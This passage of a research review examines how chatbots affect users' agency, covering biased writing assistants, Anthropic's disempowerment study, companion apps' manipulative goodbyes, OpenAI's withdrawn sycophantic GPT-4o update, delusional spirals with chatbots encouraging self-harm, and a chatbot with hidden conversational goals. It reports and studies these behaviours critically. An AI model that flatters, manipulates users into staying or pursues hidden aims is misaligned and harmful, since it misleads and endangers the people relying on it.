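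The 60-point gap arose in the conversations between people and chatbots. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that people often didn't know which details to give, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that the answers mixed good advice with bad. In another scenario, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. If someone asks the chatbot only why new mothers get so tired, it may reasonably talk about sleep, whereas a doctor would ask about her breathing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that asking such questions is a large part of a doctor's skill, and that tests which give a model a complete case don't measure it.

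All three models are now old, and newer ones may prompt users with better questions. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't close the gap, because these models already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required. The participants were also acting out symptoms from a written description. A real patient knows things that a description leaves out, but may be too frightened or ill to explain them well.

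### Whose opinion a co-written text expresses

Writing assistants that complete people's sentences can change what those people think about the subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a GPT-3-era assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, according to independent judges, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Most participants hadn't noticed that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explains why in the article: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

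Williams-Ceci and colleagues, again including Naaman, tested the idea with more people and more serious subjects. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When someone typed "In my view," the assistant might finish the sentence with a claim that the death penalty violates the American constitution. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) reports that people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people without it. About three-quarters of people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

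Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Writers therefore can't avoid the influence just by typing every word themselves, and checking how much of the text came from a machine won't detect it. The assistant also moved people more than reading the same points as ordinary text did, possibly because suggestions arrive while writers are still working out what they think, so they start judging the assistant's reasons before finding their own.

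People remained as easy to influence, or nearly as easy, when the researchers added a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. That may be the wrong kind of warning, since the suggestion about the constitution is one side of a legal argument rather than an error a reader could look up and correct. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

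Users of a writing assistant have already chosen the subject, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot depended on its subject coming up in conversation. In both writing-assistant studies, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias. The experiments show how far a biased assistant can shift people's views over one essay, but not how biased commercial assistants are or whether the shift lasts.

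### Better individual work and less variety

A tool that makes similar suggestions to everybody can improve each person's work while making it all more alike. The AI agents in *The Basic B*** Effect* reduced variety, but people had left the whole choice to them. Contractor and Reyes looked for a similar loss of variety in their students' essays. Graders rated the essays written with access to AI 0.34 standard deviations higher in overall quality, but those essays were no more similar to one another than the essays written without it.

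This is only mildly reassuring. Every student worked from the same set question and short introductory text, so the essays would probably have had a lot in common anyway. Most of the students who used the chatbot wanted explanations rather than finished paragraphs, and the graders marked accuracy, evidence and style, not originality. Someone who asks for a complete wedding speech leaves far more to the model than these students did, and a thousand such speeches could well resemble one another even if each is better than what the speaker would have written alone.

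Opinions could become more alike in the same way, as Naaman fears, but the shift he and his colleagues measured doesn't establish that they do. If an assistant moves everyone half a point in the same direction, the average opinion changes but people remain as far apart as before. They become more alike only if the people furthest from the assistant's position move the most.

### Results from models since replaced

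Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. StudentBench, which used models from 2026, is the main exception. Measurements of how well people perform with a tool go out of date fastest. A programmer with a current assistant would probably have finished Shen and Tamkin's tasks sooner, so the two-minute difference is weak evidence of how much time AI saves now.

Findings about what people learn may last longer, because they depend on whether people do the thinking themselves. GPT-4 could already solve the Turkish students' problems well enough for them to rely on it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between newer and older models, perhaps because coursework seldom needed the extra ability. Better models may even increase students' reliance,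 since students have less reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Testing people without their tools can seem artificial. Some phone users in 2001 worried that an electronic memory would weaken their own. Many people today couldn't recite a friend's number, but it hardly matters because they have their phone whenever they want to call. On this view, an exam without AI measures a skill people will seldom need, and researchers should ask what people can do with the tools they will have.

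AI also lets people do things they couldn't do before, and in those cases they have no earlier skill to lose. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do. A test without AI would not measure this gain.

The argument works for phone numbers because the phone is nearly always available, it stores them accurately, and nothing else depends on knowing them. It fails for school maths because other skills depend on it. A pupil who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra and will have trouble noticing when a chatbot has misunderstood her question. In the medical experiment, the chatbots had the necessary information, but people still needed some medical sense to know what to tell them.

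Programming is a harder case, because people disagree about how much checking AI-written code still needs. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of just over a hundred developers, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Human colleagues write bugs too, so this figure doesn't show that AI code is worse. Only 25% of the developers read every line of AI-written code before running it. The share was between 10% and 13% among those with up to seven years' experience and at least half among those with more. Many of the careful readers must have learned to program before these assistants existed. If reading code well takes years of writing it, developers who start with AI may find it harder to learn to supervise it.

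Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that a programmer who uses AI in place of practice can produce the same work as one who uses it to practise more. Employers may therefore not notice the difference. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found patterns suggesting that supervised contests, which ban AI, tend to admit programmers who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it in place of practice.

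People may also give up understanding knowingly. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built better games faster, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features without the agent, its users did little better than the others, although they started with better code. The agent's users reported that they understood their code less well, but students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. That preference is sensible for a throwaway game but not for a hospital's booking system, where someone will have to find the fault when the agent is unavailable or has caused it.

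## Conversation logs, audits and cases from deployed systems

Experiments can't show how often people choose on their own to let a chatbot settle personal matters. Measuring this requires records of ordinary use, and the companies that run chatbots hold most of them. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations from that company's records for disempowerment potential. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025.

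### The forest example

Sharma and colleagues explain the three parts of situational disempowerment with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. Her beliefs would be wrong if a chatbot led her to think the site was degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Her judgement wouldn't really be hers if she knew about the species but came to rank economic need above wildlife under a pressure she didn't notice. Her action wouldn't fit her values if she knew the facts and cared about the forest but, short of time, had the chatbot write a comment on the plan that didn't say what she thinks. A chatbot could also mislead her in the other direction, by persuading her that scrubland is precious forest.

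Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed that skill to see a situation accurately, or to judge and act by their own values.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential. A doctor has a lot of potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what the patient understands about her illness. Whether the patient ends up disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that position. To count disempowerment as actual, the researchers looked for signs of it in the conversation, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message or describing something she had done because of a false belief.

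### How the researchers sorted the conversations

Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user meant harm, since a chatbot shouldn't empower someone to cause it. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four things that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. Finally, the software grouped summaries of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

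For actions, a case would rate as mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" but keeps control, and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. A single request for a message to a partner, like the woman's, would probably rate as mild.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate check, Haiku wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

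### How common each kind was

The table below gives the rates of disempowerment potential from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column, from Sharma and colleagues, shows how often Opus found signs that disempowerment had actually happened.

| What could go wrong | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
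| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The rates varied widely by subject. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, though the figure is nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use.

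Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale by supposing that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for false beliefs. The number of people could be smaller, since one person could have several of these conversations. The estimate also assumes that every chatbot behaves like Claude and attracts similar users, though Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between providers.

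When events are this rare, a few rating errors can greatly distort the measured rate. Out of every 100,000 conversations, about 7,350 reached Opus, which rated 76 as having severe potential for false beliefs. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 50 of the 7,350 (0.7%), two-thirds of the severe cases would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates, and the difference between 8% and under 1% is much more reliable than the exact figure of 0.076%.

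The researchers think the figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because most people never tell a chatbot how a message was received. That seems right for regretted messages but is less clear for false beliefs. Opus had to judge whether a belief was false from the user's account alone, and the researchers had only a handful of examples to test those judgments on.

### What users asked for

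Users mostly sought these replies out, asking "what should I do?", "am I wrong?" and "write this for me", and they seldom pushed back. Claude rarely made things up. False beliefs most often came from Claude sycophantically agreeing with something the user already suspected, and they were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude told some users that a partner was manipulative or a narcissist after hearing only the user's side.

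When users delegated actions, Claude typically supplied complete scripts. Some people asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation for the next message to send to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending it. A few later wrote that they had immediately regretted a message, or that "it wasn't me".

Conversations that could lead to false beliefs tended to escalate, with each confirmation becoming the basis for a larger claim, as Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals would predict. Requests for verdicts and scripts mostly stayed at the same level, perhaps because someone who wants help with a text message one day will want similar help the next.

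Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic will not be enough, because people are voluntarily giving up their judgement. This is partly fair, since deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and a person with a good reason to want a quick answer should be able to get one. But a user who asks "am I wrong?" hasn't chosen to be flattered, and may take a flattering answer as an honest opinion.

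### Ratings from users and from a preference model

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of potential and in every subject area. The share was below average in conversations where users had acted and come to regret it.

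The second result is partly a product of the method, because Opus used regret as one sign that an action had gone wrong. A more worrying result is that users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them still rated their conversations above average. A company that relied on ratings would learn about a message that ended badly for a user, but would miss a conspiracy theory that a user had come to believe. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more cautious replies. The experiments on flattery provide better evidence that people prefer agreement.

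Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, gives higher scores to disempowering ones. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that might elicit such answers from a chatbot, and the researchers kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times. The researchers took N of these answers, selected the one the preference model scored highest, and tracked how often the selected answer was disempowering as N grew. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, that rate should rise.

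Disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common. A preference model that always avoided them would have done far better. If half the answers to a prompt were disempowering, it would have to choose one only when all N were disempowering, which for N = 5 would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Anthropic had trained the actual preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it offered no real protection against disempowering ones.

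The test for disempowering answers is open to question, though. In one example, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both answers shown tell the user to eat and then return to the report. The answer phrased as orders scored 0.838 and counted as disempowering, while the one that ends by leaving the decision to the user scored −0.139 and didn't. It is hard to see what the user loses by being told to eat. Sharma and colleagues admit that Opus, which classified the answers, sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best". A chatbot could learn to add such phrases without giving users any more control.

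### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, whereas a change caused by the new models alone should have appeared almost at once. People also rated more conversations about personal subjects as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs that users were vulnerable increased especially fast, and people may simply have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

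People's reasons for leaving a rating may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 500 are complaints that Claude got something basic wrong and 40, or 4%, have disempowerment potential. A year later Claude makes fewer mistakes, so there are only 250 complaints and 750 rated conversations. If 40 still have disempowerment potential, the rate is now 5.3%, even though there are no more of these conversations than before. Sharma and colleagues can't say how much each explanation contributed. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, which is compatible with the rise if people were bringing Claude more of the questions on which flattery does damage.

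### A company studying its own product

Anthropic has an obvious interest in low figures, and it used its own models to rate conversations with its models. But it also published several unflattering results, and the researchers released their classifier instructions for other companies to use. Outsiders still can't check the ratings against the original conversations.

The more serious limitation is that the study looked at each conversation separately. A man who asked for one script a week for a year would appear as 52 mild cases, if he appeared at all, and nobody would see that he had stopped writing his own messages. The study also couldn't show that a woman who asked for scripts in January no longer needed them by March. It didn't try to count the conversations that left people more capable, which many users say they have had.

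Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a follow-up using 1 million conversations. About 6% came from people who wanted advice on what to do next, such as whether to take a job. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). That makes about 5,400 sycophantic conversations in the million. The 25% for relationships measures something different from the 8% with disempowerment potential, since a chatbot can flatter someone about a first date without doing any harm.

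Figures from other companies are scarcer and harder to compare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

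The figures for suicidal thoughts and psychosis describe people's mental state, not ChatGPT's effect on it. Many would have been as ill without ChatGPT, and some may have got help sooner because of it. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve. The clinicians it hired to judge ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of them.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

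Few researchers can get logs like these, but anyone can download a companion app and record what it does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate the user. It chatted with each companion for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking.

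On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. The table covers both the audit and this experiment. The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

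| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 |
| Suggesting it's too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Claiming to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Demanding an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 |
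| Hinting at something to come | Wants to say "one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraining the user | Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on talking | 3% | Not tested |

The hint worked best, keeping people in the chat for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after an ordinary goodbye. Curiosity explained most of this effect. With the other tactics, people often wrote back because they were annoyed. Enjoyment didn't account for the extra messages in any group. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. People repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them and replied politely in 43%, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings; one person, after several pleas, told it to take care of itself too.

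An extra minute and a half is a small loss, and these people had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, but it might on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Competition could therefore discourage the crudest tactics, but it seems less likely to discourage the hint, which kept people talking longest and drew a negative reaction from only 4% of those who carried on talking.

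The 37.4% is the share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply, and most conversations end without a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations on three other chatbot services. If users of companion apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. People who talk for longer say goodbye more often, so the most involved users would get these replies most often.

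The audit can't show why the apps behave like this. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so a plea to stay might come from a melodramatic character that somebody wrote for fun. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the plea is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to keep people talking. The results for Flourish do show that an app can offer companionship and let people leave.

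Companion apps can also manipulate users through features outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a researcher followed a script on each of five popular companion apps, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, while colleagues noted every "dark pattern", a design that benefits the company at the user's expense. All five apps had many. Linky includes slot-machine games. HiWaifu plays a full-screen advert whenever the user opens a chat, and suggests similar characters whenever the user closes one. Counting these features shows what users will encounter, but not how many stay longer or spend more as a result.

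Longer relationships can bring out behavior that four exchanges won't. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. Companions had coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and started unwanted sexual exchanges. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide.

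### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

A single case like that threat is a different kind of evidence from a rate. One of the most informative cases is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

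OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of scores, including scores for correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

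In this case, a company trained on users' approval and got a more sycophantic product, which adds to Sharma and colleagues' finding about ratings. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation is its own early assessment. The explanation also gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The flattery was strong enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days of release, but a milder version that scored equally well in testing might have stayed.

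### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

The worst documented cases involve people who lost touch with reality during long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported suffering psychological harm, or whose families reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

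In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots said that the user or the user's ideas had great significance. In 21%, they claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have become romantic.

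Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in just over half of these cases, but in about 10% they encouraged or assisted self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them in either 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that its systems have sometimes failed in sensitive situations and lists safeguards in long conversations among the things it needs to improve.

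Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but this is weaker evidence about what causes delusions than it seems. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic when it summarised what the user had just said, which good listeners also do, and such summaries made up 36% of all chatbot messages. The study also had no comparison group of users who stayed well, who may have received just as much flattery. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human judges on 78% of the messages they checked.

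Character.AI has faced lawsuits, and one of its chatbots allegedly played a key role in the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, the best-known death connected with the service. The company later stopped offering open-ended role-play to users under 18. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. According to press reports that Rauh and colleagues cite, the chatbot had given him detailed instructions. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards.

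A lawsuit begins with the plaintiff's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. But if the full log survives, it can establish what the chatbot wrote. A single authentic log in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal person proves that such replies happen in real use. Researchers can also learn from it what to look for, since a classifier searching millions of conversations will find only the kinds of harm that someone has specified.

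It is much harder to establish from a log that the person would have been all right without the chatbot. Delusions and suicide long predate chatbots, and a service with 800 million weekly users will have many who would have become ill anyway. Moore and colleagues recruited people because they had come to harm, partly through a support group, so their logs can't show how often this happens. Nineteen cases are compatible with a few dozen victims worldwide or hundreds of thousands. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases. Those records would help to show how many cases there are, but researchers would still need to follow similar people who didn't use a chatbot to find out how many of the cases chatbots caused.

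## What users say in interviews, diaries and surveys

Chat logs don't show what happens after the user closes the app, so researchers have also interviewed small groups of users at length, collected diaries and polled thousands of people. Much of what people describe is how capable they feel, or their perceived agency.

### Daily chatbot users in three countries

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, carried out between April and July 2025. Participants first made short videos about three noteworthy experiences with a chatbot, good or bad. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, asking about their lives as well as their chats. In each country, four participants also did a joint interview with a friend or relative, who might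 see things differently. Twelve people did another interview later.

Most often, people described feeling more able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sort these gains into five kinds.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Get particular tasks done | Liam was fixing a door, and ChatGPT recognised a part he couldn't name |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar talks about philosophy with a chatbot to organise his thoughts |
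| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela uses a chatbot to calm down until she can think straight |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy has AI work out an interviewer's personality from LinkedIn, then plans for the interview |
| Structural | Find a way through institutions, or change them | Koh, who has an autistic son, learned enough to test whether clinicians knew their subject |

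Some of these gains are easier to confirm than others. Anyone can check whether Liam's door works. Angela credits her chatbot with reversing her prediabetes, and a blood test could confirm the recovery but not its cause. Charmaine, in Singapore, says that AI's help with emails and meetings has brought her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. Her payslips would show the pay rise, but she might have got it without AI. Nobody could test the claim by Rhonda, an American business owner, that AI has taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

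Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be only greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. Confidence can still be useful. Sheilagh, an early-career musician, says her chatbot reminds her of her good qualities and seems "invested in my growth". Chatbots encourage a great many people, so its encouragement tells her little about her talent, but it may keep her practising.

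Google funded the study, and the researchers worked at Google or the firm Gemic. Google has an interest in evidence that chatbots make people feel capable. However, 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product, and the paper gives plenty of space to their worries.

### Why mistakes didn't drive people away

Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered more to her than one ruined evening. When Sal, a medical student, got investment advice that relied on an invented figure, he laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

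Beacock and colleagues argue that users judge a chatbot by how capable they feel with its help. Many researchers assume instead that people use a machine more as it proves reliable and less when it fails. The users' approach can be sensible, since a chatbot that saves someone half an hour on each of nine tasks and wastes two hours on the tenth still saves two and a half hours overall.

Users can count only the chatbot mistakes they notice, and they will count an error they miss as a success. Dagmar, a German lawyer who uses chatbots for translation, said wrong results can be so believable that she struggles to tell them from right ones.

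The choice of participants also explains part of the result. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a bad mistake was unlikely to be in the study. The study shows how committed users explain staying, but it doesn't measure how many people stopped because of errors.

### Who felt the largest gains

People whose lives were unpredictable, or who had little support, tended to report the largest gains. Angela was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and said her former best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited the chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends and interests, used AI for lesson plans and emails.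 He felt it made him more efficient, but not that it had changed his life.

Users' confidence in their own judgement mattered too. Lila would ask ChatGPT to improve an email, revise the draft again and again, and then blame herself for the wasted time. She assumed that whatever ChatGPT wrote must be better than her own work. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. Isaac, who had always felt in control of his life, used AI often but didn't feel that it made him more capable.

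So the people who felt they gained most may also have been the least protected from bad advice. Nathan has friends who could tell him if a chatbot's advice was bad, but Angela's chatbot had replaced the friend who might once have done that for her. The chatbot may also have been the best help available to her. The pattern is tentative because Beacock and colleagues used the same few hours of interviews to judge both how stable people's lives were and how much they had gained.

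### More capable, but no more powerful

People who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. Elsa, a German actor and writer, said of what AI would do to society, "I can't stop it. It's just going to happen."

Beacock and colleagues use "structural agency" to mean both navigating institutions and changing them, but nearly all their examples are about navigating them. Koh, a participant, could use AI to question a clinician more sharply but not to add places to a support programme. Other participants used AI to put job descriptions into plain language so that they could tailor their applications. This helps an applicant most when few others do it, because if everyone applying for the same job uses the same tool, all their applications may improve but still only one of them gets the job.

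Chatbots may not be to blame for the feeling of powerlessness, since few people felt able to influence the labour market before they had one. Politics probably matters too. Nathan trusted Singapore's government to regulate AI for the good of society. In the United States, 67% of adults have little or no confidence that their government can regulate it effectively, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

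Americans also make little use of AI for politics. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in September, shortly before the midterm elections, only 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide how to vote (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Because people mostly use AI for work and searches, it is unlikely to make them feel more powerful as citizens.

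### Feeds that people didn't endorse

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young American adults did on a feed with what they said they wanted from one. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, giving more to the types they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with them more than with low-quality ones.

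Kim and colleagues deliberately kept only people who had engaged with a type of low-quality post but given it one coin or none, so the study can't show how common this gap between engagement and coins is. Some of the gaps may also have been small, because people had ten coins for eight posts, which makes one coin close to an equal share. The explanations that the remaining 20 people, aged 19 to 24, gave for the gap are more useful evidence.

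Participants mostly blamed the ranking. One had liked a single post about a conspiracy theory and then received a flood of them. The people most satisfied with their feeds were those who felt in charge, such as the one who wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content." But that person had also just engaged with posts of a kind they said they hardly wanted, so people can feel in control of a feed even when their clicks don't match their values.

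In the interviews, each participant arranged posts for an imagined liberal activist, undecided 18-year-old or young conservative. Most tried to make the feed balanced and accurate, and on average the results resembled a ranking by engagement less than random orderings did. Four participants came close to the engagement ranking, two of them on purpose because they were thinking as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources to trust. They could honestly say what they valued, but they would still need help to act on it.

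Kim and colleagues used imagined readers so that participants would feel less need to make their own habits look good. But people often recommend worthier things to others than they choose for themselves, so the feed a participant would assign to an 18-year-old stranger may not be one she would use herself.

### Judging whether a chatbot has an agenda

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk with a chatbot called Day for about a month. At the start of each session, a language model read all of the person's earlier conversations and wrote a psychological profile and a list of goals, such as understanding the roots of the person's guilt. Day also had instructions either to explore each subject in depth or to act bored and change it. Participants knew that Day was an AI that imitates people but didn't know about the goals or instructions.

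Half of the participants felt at times that Day had its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. One felt pushed and needed time to relax. Another said she was just responding to Day, which "had more control". Several liked its initiative, and one thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do.

People who felt the pressure didn't always recognize its purpose. When Yun and colleagues showed participants Day's profiles and goals, one said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals." All 22 came to see their conversations differently. One had thought that Day learned not to probe, then discovered that this version never probed very deeply. Another decided that Day had been the "mastermind" of their talks. A third didn't care, saying that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum, though the comparison is less convincing for a machine with a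 list of things to find out about its user.

Pushiness seems a poor guide to whether a chatbot has a hidden aim. A friend who asks too many questions may only be curious, and in the study by Sabour and colleagues, most of the people steered towards harmful options had found the chatbots helpful. People's accounts may still be inaccurate after they read the hidden plan, because they may start to see it in every exchange.

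Day's goals were also unusual, since they were mostly about getting to know people, so the study can't show whether participants would have recognised an attempt to sell them something. But Day did affect what some participants did. One man and his girlfriend went to a bookshop because Day suggested it.

### What Claude's users told Claude

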